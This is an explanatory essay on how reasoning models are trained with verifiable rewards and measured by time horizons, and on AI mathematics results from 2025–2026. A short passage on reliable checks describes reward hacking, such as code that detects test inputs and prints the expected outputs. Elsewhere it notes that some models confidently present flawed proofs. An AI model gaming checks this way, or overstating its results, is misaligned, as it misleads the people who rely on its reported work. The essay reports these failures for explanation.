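# Long reasoning in hard mathematics and whether it carries over to long real-world tasks

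## What long reasoning, automatic checks and long agentic tasks are

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers first train it on large amounts of human writing. Since OpenAI introduced its o1 models in September 2024, many developers have added a stage of training in which the model attempts hard problems and learns to work at length before it answers. The most striking results have been in mathematics. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, recounts that the official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad marked AI solutions by the same criteria they used for human contestants. In November 2026 the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture from 1859. He also reported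 that Anthropic had since used Claude to shorten the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

If a model can write a very long proof in which every line passes checking, should we expect it to be able to run a month-long project whose outcome nobody can score automatically, such as choosing and pursuing a new research direction? The answer depends on what "long" and "carry over" mean, and both terms have several meanings.

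### Reasoning and training

A small problem can illustrate most of the vocabulary: what remainder does 7¹⁰⁰ leave on division by 5?

A **chain of thought** is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. For the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5, it might read: 7 leaves remainder 2; 2⁴ is 16, which leaves remainder 1; 100 is 25 fours; so the remainder is 1. The term comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), which showed that large models would write out such steps if the prompt contained a few worked examples. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the technique raised accuracy from 16% to 47% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Newer models write these chains without worked examples because their training rewarded chains that end in correct answers.

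**Test-time compute** is the computation a model uses on a problem after training. The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, describes two main ways to use it: let the model write a longer chain of thought, or let it try the same problem many times and pick one of the answers. Developers can also set several agents to work in parallel. For the remainder problem, a developer could collect 64 solutions and take the most common answer. OpenAI's o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle in the ARC-AGI benchmark and scored 88%, but OpenAI did not disclose how it chose among the attempts. Making many attempts helps little without a way to tell which one is good.

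A **rollout** is one complete attempt at a task, from the prompt to the final answer or action. The 64 solutions above are 64 rollouts.

**Supervised fine-tuning (SFT)** trains a model to imitate written examples, while **reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR)** rewards a model when its attempt at a task passes an automatic check. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, applied both to the same starting model. For SFT, they had a larger model write solutions, discarded those with wrong final answers, and trained the smaller model to reproduce the rest. For RLVR, the smaller model wrote its own solutions and was rewarded for correct answers. On the remainder problem, SFT would train the model to reproduce the four steps above word by word. RLVR would give the model only the question, then make it more likely to write the chains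 that had ended in 1. The name RLVR comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a training recipe that replaced a learned model of human preferences with a function that tests whether the answer is right.

### What makes a check reliable

A **reliable check** accepts good work and rejects bad work with few errors, and takes little effort compared with doing the work. For the remainder problem, a program compares the model's answer with the stored answer. A long proof needs a stronger check, such as **Lean**, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Olympiad judges are also accurate, but their time is expensive, and a training run may need millions of verdicts.

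A task can have a definite answer and still be hard to check. Toner gives the example of a chemist who asks whether a certain reaction pathway will yield a certain substance, which takes a laboratory experiment to find out. Conversely, many different poems can satisfy the same fixed constraints, yet anyone can quickly see whether a given poem does.

**Reward hacking** means satisfying the check without doing what the check was meant to measure. A model that guesses "1" on the remainder problem gets the full reward, and a blind guess among the five possible remainders is right a fifth of the time. In programming, a model can write code that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the key advantage of RLVR is that it has no learned, fallible reward model, but acknowledges that one failure remains, which is that incorrect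 solutions can pass verification. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, scores its tasks automatically but still searches the runs for reward hacks, using language models, keywords and human reviewers, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

### Agentic tasks and the time horizon

In an **agentic task**, the model acts through tools, sees the results and decides what to do next. A surrounding program, called the scaffold, passes the model's commands to a computer and returns the output. This loop repeats until the model finishes or reaches its limit on time or text. METR's typical case is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

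A **time horizon** is the length of task, measured in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate. To estimate one, METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates success to human time. In the version METR used for comparing fields, leaving aside a correction for lucky guesses, the curve has the form

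$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6 for its original software and research tasks, so that each doubling of length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. With that slope, a model with a four-hour horizon would complete about 77% of one-hour tasks and 35% of eight-hour tasks.

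The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

A model's horizon measures the length of tasks it can complete by how long they take people, not by how long the model can be left alone. Press accounts of METR's November 2026 update, such as *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), put the newest models at about one human working week. Such a model need not run for a week, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their running time also varies with the hardware and set-up, which makes it a poor measure of ability. Human time is useful because, as METR's *Measuring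 AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) found, the time an expert needs for a task strongly predicts whether a model can do it.

The prediction does not hold for every kind of length. In METR's comparison across fields, the length of a video was a poor guide to how hard it was to answer questions about it. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos under two minutes and still scored 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Quantity alone does not make a task long either. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could split the work.

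METR's testers come to each task without the background that an employee would have, so a two-hour task is one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

### Three things that "long" can mean

One way a task can be long is by having many **dependent steps**. Each line of a derivation uses earlier lines, so a false line can invalidate everything that relies on it. The remainder problem has four such steps, and a research proof may have thousands.

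Another consists of **many actions in a changing environment**. The model acts, the environment changes in response, and the best next action depends on that change. Other people make this harder. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that real workplace tasks connect to other tasks and that goals shift during the work. METR says its own tasks differ from real ones partly because they have no other agents to cooperate or compete with, rarely involve scarce resources, and rarely punish a mistake (quoted in Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph*).

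A task can also be long because of a **late verdict**, a long wait before anyone knows whether the work succeeded. This matters a great deal for training because it limits how often a model gets feedback. If a rollout on a mathematics problem takes ten minutes and the check is immediate, one copy of a model working without a break receives about 4,300 verdicts in thirty days, compared with one for a project that takes a month. Feedback can be sparse even on much shorter work. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) describes the rewards as highly sparse when a model uses tools to solve a problem and the check covers only the outcome. Some work never gets a clear verdict because people disagree about whether the result was good.

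These kinds of length come apart, as a few cases show.

| Task | Many dependent steps | Changing environment | Late verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a long proof in Lean | Yes | No | No |
| Debugging a large program that has good tests | Yes | Yes | No |
| Predicting whether a chemical synthesis will work | Sometimes | No | Yes |
| Choosing and pursuing a new research direction | Yes | Yes | Yes |

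A proof has many dependent steps but often none of the other features on this list. The axioms stay the same while the model works, and if it deletes a false start, it loses only the computation spent on it. There are partial exceptions. A model that writes Lean code and reads the error messages is carrying out an agentic task, though a predictable one, since the same code always produces the same response. A proof in ordinary prose may wait months for a referee to check it.

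METR's time horizons are measured on tasks that fall between long mathematical reasoning and long real-world projects. The tasks require many actions as well as connected reasoning, but each is self-contained and a program scores it at the end. According to a January 2026 note on the measure's limits by one of its main developers at METR (2026), most months-long tasks people do require collaboration, and none of METR's tasks involved going back and forth with a human. Even a measured horizon of one month would therefore leave it partly open whether a model could complete a long project that no program scores.

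### Three things that "transfer" can mean

**Transfer**, in the strict sense, is improvement on one kind of task caused by training on another. People also use the word for two weaker or different claims, and evidence for one of the three claims often doesn't support the others.

Testing whether training on mathematics improves other skills requires training one model on mathematics alone and measuring its other skills before and after. When Huan and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, their model's score on a coding benchmark rose from 29.7 to 40.6. Because the training questions were all mathematical, the gain supports the claim that mathematical training improves other skills. It provides little evidence about month-long projects, since the tests were question sets and short programming problems.

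A correlational claim is only that models good at mathematics are also good at other things. METR's comparison supports this for some fields but doesn't show what causes it. In 2025 the leading models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on mathematics contests, science questions and software alike. Those models had been trained heavily on code as well as mathematics, so their skill at software may not come from the mathematics training at all. The correlation also had limits, since horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks that required operating a computer through its visual interface.

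Another claim is that the training method works outside mathematics. *Chart Specification* (2026) cites uses of RLVR for machine translation and for analysing computer logs, and extends the approach to writing code that reproduces a chart. These examples show that developers can build a useful reward for other tasks, but not that a model which had practised only mathematics would translate better.

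Product announcements rarely give enough detail to distinguish the causal claim from the claim about method. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, was trained by reinforcement learning on new browsing tasks. Toner could not tell whether OpenAI had found a way to check browsing at scale, which would be the same method in a new field, or whether a little browsing practice was enough because the underlying model had already learned to reason on mathematics and code.

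The difference matters most for projects with no automatic check, because RLVR cannot train a model on them directly, however well it works in translation. A model could succeed on them only by using skills learned on other tasks, or by training on a much smaller number of examples that people graded by hand. Toner guesses that developers will find automatic checks for a modest number of new fields, and that the resulting skills will then spread far enough for small, hand-made datasets to suffice for much of the rest.

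## How long models now reason on hard mathematics

Between July 2025 and November 2026, AI models went from solving olympiad problems to producing claimed solutions to problems that had been open for decades. In that time, the largest reported effort behind a single result grew from hours of reasoning to days of work by thousands of agents. The published durations are hard to compare because some describe a single line of reasoning and others describe many agents working in parallel. The laboratories also chose which results to announce.

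### From the olympiad to research problems

An unreleased OpenAI model solved five of the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said the model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary prose. Three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the score. Wei's colleague Noam Brown said that o1 thought for seconds and Deep Research for minutes, while this model "thinks for hours". Wei estimated that top contestants need about six seconds for a GSM8K word problem and about 100 minutes for an olympiad problem.

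OpenAI disclosed little about its method. The Decoder's *OpenAI's math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* lists the architecture and the cost per problem among the missing details, and mentions hints that several agents worked together. The mathematician Terence Tao warned at the time that such details can change a score enormously. He pointed out that a team of students would do far better if they could work together for days and their leader submitted only the best of six solutions.

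The model produced no solution to the sixth problem, and Wei said it had recognised that it didn't have one. Other models have confidently given flawed proofs. In February 2026 eleven mathematicians set a challenge called First Proof, consisting of ten research problems they had solved but not published. When the organisers tried publicly available systems, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, the systems produced proofs for all ten. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, only two passed expert review.

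OpenAI ran an internal model on the same ten problems and at first judged six of its proofs likely to be correct. After the organisers' commentary and further analysis by other mathematicians, it withdrew its claim for problem 2. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that at least five proofs are likely to be correct and that several others are still under review. OpenAI's staff sometimes suggested retrying a strategy that had looked fruitful, asked the model to expand proofs after experts had commented, and for some problems picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI conceded that this was not a properly controlled evaluation. However, because the organisers had fixed the list of problems in advance, First Proof shows failures as well as successes, which few later announcements do.

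By that month, a version of GPT-5.2 inside a scaffold had already spent roughly 12 hours deriving and proving a formula in particle physics, according to an OpenAI report quoted in a Lean community discussion (2026).

### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2*n*. In a grid of points with whole-number coordinates, a point far from the edge has four others at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those longer distances into 1, so the grid then has about 8*n* unit distances.

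Some larger numbers are sums of two squares in more ways, but they correspond to longer steps, which need a larger grid. Erdős balanced the two effects to reach $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs, for a constant *C*. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better. Refuting this required a fixed δ > 0 and ever larger sets of *n* points with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ unit distances. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal general-purpose model had found such sets.

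The **Gaussian integers**, numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are integers and *i* is the square root of −1, explain why there are 16 steps. A step of *a* across and *b* up corresponds to *a* + *bi*, and its squared length is *a*² + *b*². In this number system, 5 factors as (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 as (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*). Multiplying one factor from each pair together, and then by 1, −1, *i* or −*i*, gives 2 × 2 × 4 = 16 numbers of squared length 65. Including 17 would double the count but multiply the squared length by 17, and each further prime would give the same doubling for a larger increase in squared length.

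The model's construction keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the number system instead. An **algebraic number field** extends the ordinary fractions by roots of a polynomial, and its degree measures how far it extends them. In a well-chosen field of degree 2*f*, one prime such as 101 splits into *f* pairs of factors rather than a single pair, so the number of ways to choose factors grows exponentially with *f*. The number of points grows exponentially too, and the proof depends on which grows faster. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, a companion paper by nine mathematicians, give a simplified version. It produces at most $A^f$ points with at least $B^f/2$ unit distances, where *A* and *B* do not depend on *f*. It follows that

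$$\frac{\log(2 \times \text{unit distances})}{\log(\text{points})} \ \ge\ \frac{\log B}{\log A}$$

If *B* is larger than *A*, the right-hand side is a fixed number above 1, and increasing *f* gives larger and larger counterexamples. The right-hand side exceeds 1 by only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸ for the fields that the nine mathematicians worked out, but any fixed excess refutes the conjecture. Will Sawin, one of the nine, then improved the construction in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). OpenAI gives his value of δ as 0.014.

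An error at either of two places would have invalidated the argument. The number of guaranteed steps is the number of ways to choose the factors divided by the field's class number, which measures how badly unique factorisation fails in that field. If the class number outgrew the number of choices as *f* increased, the proof would guarantee no useful steps. The argument therefore uses a 1964 theorem of Golod and Shafarevich to build an infinite sequence of fields in which the class numbers stay small enough.

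The other weak point is geometric. The field gives each number *f* complex coordinates, but only one is used as a position in the plane. A step must have length 1 in every coordinate, or it may move points out of the bounded region where the proof counts them. The model chose fields in which a step with length 1 in one coordinate has length 1 in all of them. A mistake that lost only a constant factor would not have been fatal, because using a higher power of the prime can make up for it.

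Sawin explains that experts missed the idea because the natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to replace the Gaussian integers with another fixed field, which gives Erdős's old bound whichever field one picks. Nothing in the calculation suggests that a growing sequence of fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from varying fields of bounded degree. He had considered letting the degree increase, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out. Most people who worked on the problem also believed the conjecture and were trying to prove it. Arul Shankar, who read the model's chain of thought, reports that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample. It went through many ideas quickly and became methodical once it had found the right one.

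Accounts of what people contributed differ. In *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, Marcus prints an email in which the writer Cal Newport says that mathematicians picked the counterexample out of a long transcript and rewrote it as a proof. Alon and colleagues say that the model generated the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Alon and colleagues were in a better position to know, since they worked from the file itself.

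Formal checks followed. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes two older theorems, and mentions an independent version of roughly 33,000 lines that assumes the same two.

OpenAI also tested how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of test-time compute. It published the results as a chart, but the accompanying text gives no success rates, running time or cost, so readers can't tell from the text whether the original solution was a typical run or a lucky one.

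### Ten Astra results and ten thousand agents

In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The results included new upper bounds on how densely spheres can pack and a proof that "non-sofic" groups exist, which had been a central open question in group theory. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* credits the arguments to an internal version of its model Astra. It says the tokens needed to find all ten would have cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of an earlier model, Sol, or about $200 per result. People prepared the manuscripts with Astra's help, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean.

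The $2,000 covers the problems that Astra solved. The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model" Astra* quotes Noam Brown as saying that OpenAI had tried other major problems without success, and that it hadn't spent much on each. OpenAI didn't say how many problems it had failed to solve or what those attempts cost. The choice of question seems to have mattered as much as the model. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, relays a report that, once people knew to ask, Sol and Anthropic's Fable also proved in ordinary chat windows that non-sofic groups exist.

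The next result took far more computation. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems is to determine whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that it can. The proof covers a fluid subject to a smooth outside force, a case the official problem statement allows.

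OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run. It started on 1 September, when staff heard a rumour that others had solved two Millennium problems, and it covered all the open ones. About 100 agents first spent some 50 hours on the related Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, and solved a version with no outside force. The staff then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The group that succeeded had on the order of 10,000 agents at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra needed another 17 hours for the Lean version. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion output tokens, out of 300 billion for all the problems attempted.

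Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, which implies about $6.5 million for the Navier–Stokes share. The actual cost may differ because the internal model has no public price.

OpenAI's staff guided the run at several points. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups, judged which problem looked most promising, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups. The successful group had received ideas this way.

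There was also a dispute over credit. The rumour concerned Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved the forced version of the Euler problem. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of the method he and Alpöge were using. OpenAI denies this and says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, but it could not rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.

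### When the Lean code and the paper disagree

Lean accepted the Navier–Stokes formalisation, and Quanta Magazine reported that this gave mathematicians confidence in the result. A formal proof of the theorem doesn't guarantee that every page of the 166-page written paper is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show how a written proof and a formal proof of the same theorem can differ, starting with a small example.

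Astra was asked to translate into Lean a proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative for *x* ≥ −1. The statement is true, but the proof used the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is wrong because at *x* = 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. Astra's Lean code used the correct factorisation and compiled. A reader who saw only that result might conclude that the original proof was sound.

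Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's paper with its code. Lemma 8.6 of the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a solution using *m* + 4 derivatives of the input, while the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5. The code therefore proves a weaker statement, and its proof sums a different series. The paper also bounds a term involving pressure by one quantity, while the code uses a second quantity as well and a substantially different argument.

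Bastounis and colleagues argue that the paper needs the same refereeing as any other, because the Lean code verifies the theorem but not the lemmas that other mathematicians may want to reuse. They take no position on whether the written proof is correct. Hansen believes that the code does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs.

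### The claims of October and November 2026

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from its unreleased model. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports advances related to three of the remaining Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that certain zeros of a function tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. The Next Web noted OpenAI's warning that results without a formal proof could contain errors (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026).

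According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, the release contains solutions to, or progress on, 372 major problems. The Czech technology site Root.cz reports that the model was given 4,000 problems. If that unconfirmed number is correct, the model made publishable progress on about 9% of them and solved a smaller share outright.

Three more results followed on 26 October. Hindustan Times describes the first as a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension, while Engadget calls it a proof of Sogge's local smoothing conjecture. Mathematicians already knew that Sogge's conjecture implies Kakeya's, so the two outlets are probably describing the same paper. The second result is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time any algorithm needs to solve certain logic problems. OpenAI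 released both manuscripts.

It withheld the third, a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five outside physicists examined the Lean version and said on 10 November that it was satisfied. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* explains that they checked whether the formalised statement matched the real problem. They published about a million lines of code but not the written proof, which they "do not claim to fully understand". The other half of the Millennium problem, the "mass gap", remains open.

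On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood. Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps that he couldn't yet fully explain. The same day he and Buckmaster claimed that Navier–Stokes solutions can break down even without an outside force.

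Press accounts disagree about the Riemann proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, from 22 November, says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified it. A few days later, the same newspaper's *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the two teams had yet reported confirming that the Lean statements express the real problems. That article also quotes James Maynard of Oxford, who was 98 or 99% sure that the proof was correct.

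Anthropic and OpenAI then published separate proofs on 23 November that VP ≠ VNP, a 1979 conjecture that some polynomials are easy to define but cannot be computed efficiently with arithmetic operations. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that Anthropic published about six hours earlier than OpenAI and admitted that no human mathematician had checked the work. Three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's Lean proof, according to Root.cz (2026).

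A day later OpenAI claimed that the work needed to multiply two *n* × *n* matrices cannot grow more slowly than $n^{9/4}$. This bound would match a method it had released in October and settle a question open since 1969. A September preprint by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims the best exponent is 2, so at least one of the two claims is wrong. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*, reports that three checkers accepted OpenAI's formal proof for algorithms that do not use division. No outside assessment of the argument had turned up by 26 November.

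None of these accounts mentions a completed journal review for any of the major results. As of late November 2026, the checks they do report differ considerably.

| Result | Machine check | Human check outside the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad problems | None reported | Three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs |
| First Proof | None reported | Expert feedback supported at least five of ten proofs |
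| Unit distance | Two Lean versions, each assuming two older theorems | Nine mathematicians verified and simplified the proof |
| Ten Astra results | Lean proofs made by Astra | No full review reported |
| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | Lean proof that differs from the paper | Mathematicians were still working through the paper |
| 722 manuscripts | Lean proofs for many, not all | No peer review at release |
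| Local smoothing; Exponential Time Hypothesis | None reported | Experts were studying the second result |
| Yang–Mills existence | Lean proof of about a million lines | Five physicists approved the formal statement |
| Riemann hypothesis | Lean proof | Reports conflict |
| Navier–Stokes without an outside force | Incomplete: a numerical certificate was missing | None reported |
| VP ≠ VNP | Lean proofs from both laboratories | None reported |
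| Matrix multiplication | Lean proof of the main exponent | None found |

### What the durations measure

The unit distance proof is the clearest case of a single run producing a hard research result. Victor Wang, one of the nine mathematicians, notes that a complete version fits in only a few pages for readers who know some algebraic number theory. But the run was long, mainly because the model tried and dropped so many ideas, and such a search doesn't require every step to be right.

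The Navier–Stokes run was long in a different sense, in that 10,000 agents working for 88 hours would amount to about a century of agent time. The run used 130 billion tokens and averaged 13 million tokens and about 270 messages per agent. The agents could divide up approaches, and people repeatedly gathered the best partial results and passed them on. The run shows that a large system can make progress on one problem for several days, but not that one model can follow a single line of reasoning for that long.

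Many independent attempts can also make a weak ability look strong. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem, a hundred independent attempts give it a 63% chance of at least one success, provided there is a way to recognise the correct answer. In practice, attempts tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled more than a hundred runs of 2025 models on 290 hard problems. Epoch AI sorted the runs into groups. Together the runs solved 165 problems, and each of 140 of those was solved by at least two groups. Different models had similar strengths, so adding another model helped less than one might expect.

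Laboratories also got several of these results by spreading their attempts over many problems. Daniel Litt, another of the nine mathematicians, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from trying entire lists of problems and solving some of them. OpenAI found the unit distance proof while testing a model on a collection of Erdős problems, but didn't say in its announcement how many there were. For the Astra results, it published costs only for the successes. Navier–Stokes is a partial exception, because OpenAI's total of 300 billion tokens includes those used on problems its agents failed to solve.

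Because of these gaps, we can't work out how likely a current model is to solve a given open problem. Melanie Matchett Wood, also among the nine, warns that we learn nothing from a published success about the times an AI wrongly claimed a proof. First Proof is still the best remedy for this, though the models it tested are now months out of date.

The length of a formal proof is also a poor measure of how far a model can reason. When Claude later shortened the Riemann proof, more than 99% of its lines turned out to be unnecessary. Lean also rejects false steps as they arise, so a model that writes a million correct lines with Lean's help may have written many wrong ones that don't appear in the finished file.

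Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who also contributed to the companion paper, suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. For the unit distance problem, the list seems short. One hint would be to look for a counterexample, and a later one would be to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded. Gowers suspects that Larry Guth and Nets Katz's 2010s proof of a related Erdős conjecture would have needed a much longer list. In May 2026 he thought AI's advantage might be limited to problems with short lists of hints, but he was betting that this limit wouldn't last.

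## Why mathematics is easy to train on

OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained the models behind these results, but the Chinese company DeepSeek has published its training methods in detail. These methods require millions of attempts at problems that the model solves only some of the time, and every attempt must be graded. In mathematics, both the problems and the grades are unusually easy to obtain.

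### One training step

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced **group relative policy optimization (GRPO)**, a reinforcement learning algorithm that DeepSeek later used to train its reasoning model R1. The "policy" is the model being trained.

A training step begins with a problem. The model writes several rollouts, which differ because it chooses each **token** (a word or part of a word) partly at random. A check gives each rollout a reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The algorithm then turns each reward into an **advantage** by comparing it with the rest of the group:

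$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where *r*ᵢ is the reward of rollout *i*, *G* is the number of rollouts and std is the standard deviation.

Suppose 2 of 8 rollouts reach the right answer. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, about +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, about −0.58. The algorithm then makes the tokens in the two correct rollouts more likely and those in the six wrong ones less likely. It limits how much one update can gain by changing a token's probability, and a penalty keeps the model close to an earlier copy of itself.

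A correct rollout gets a larger advantage when fewer rollouts in its group are correct. If one rollout in eight is correct, its advantage is +2.65. If seven are correct, each gets +0.38, and the one failure gets −2.65.

If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the formula divides zero by zero. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains models to use tools on mathematics problems, adds a small constant to the denominator so that the advantage is zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO that keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong rollout. Either way, the model learns nothing from the problem, although the developer has paid for eight rollouts.

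Training therefore needs problems of middling difficulty. If a model solves a problem with probability *p*, the chance that eight independent rollouts include both a success and a failure is

$$1 - p^8 - (1-p)^8$$

If a model makes eight attempts at a problem, the chance that some succeed and others fail is 99% for a problem it solves half the time, but only 8% for one it solves once in a hundred attempts, and under 1% for one it solves once in a thousand. A famous open problem would be useless for training a model that has no realistic chance of solving it. Problems also stop being useful as the model improves, because it will soon solve the old ones every time.

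Computer-generated problems are one way to keep up. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley et al., 2025) provides more than 100 generators that produce puzzles and problems at any chosen difficulty, each with a program that checks the answers. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small model to spell words backwards, starting with three-letter words and making them longer whenever the model's success rate passed 70% over 20 training steps. This model learned faster than one that practised on all lengths from the start, and it finished with better results even on the longest words. This is a single toy task, but the result is what we would expect from the advantage formula.

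GRPO also saves computation compared with its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how much reward a partly written rollout will earn. GRPO instead uses the group's average reward as its baseline. This works only if the model can attempt the same problem many times from the same starting point.

### How a reward for the answer can lengthen the reasoning

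In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed how far this method could go without worked solutions. They trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, starting from a model that had only learned to predict text. For mathematics, the reward depended on whether the final answer matched the stored one, plus a bonus for using the right format. They did not reward careful reasoning or longer responses.

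Each training step used 32 questions with 16 rollouts each, for a total of about 5.3 million rollouts over 10,400 steps. The model's average score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model's responses also grew steadily longer, and it began to re-examine its own steps and try other approaches. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in its reasoning. In Guo and colleagues' example, the model squares both sides of an equation twice, reaches an awkward fourth-degree polynomial, stops, and starts again from the original equation.

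A reward for the answer alone can produce this behaviour because checking makes a correct answer more likely. Suppose half of a model's rollouts include a check of the working and are right 50% of the time, while the other half don't and are right 25% of the time. The overall success rate is 37.5%, so in a large group the rollouts with a check have an average advantage of about +0.26 and the others about −0.26. Training then makes checking more common, which makes the responses longer.

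One detail of the R1-Zero run supports this explanation. After about 8,200 steps, the researchers doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The old limit had apparently been cutting off useful reasoning. However, this was not a controlled experiment, because there was no second run that kept the old limit.

Longer responses don't always mean better reasoning. The GRPO formula in *DeepSeekMath* averages over the tokens in each rollout, so each token in a wrong 10,000-token answer gets a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 1,000-token answer. A model that keeps failing can therefore drift towards longer wrong answers. The variant in *Reasoning Curriculum* removes this bias by averaging over all the tokens in the group. The formula Guo and colleagues published for R1 doesn't have the bias either, so the bias probably doesn't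 explain the growth in response length they saw.

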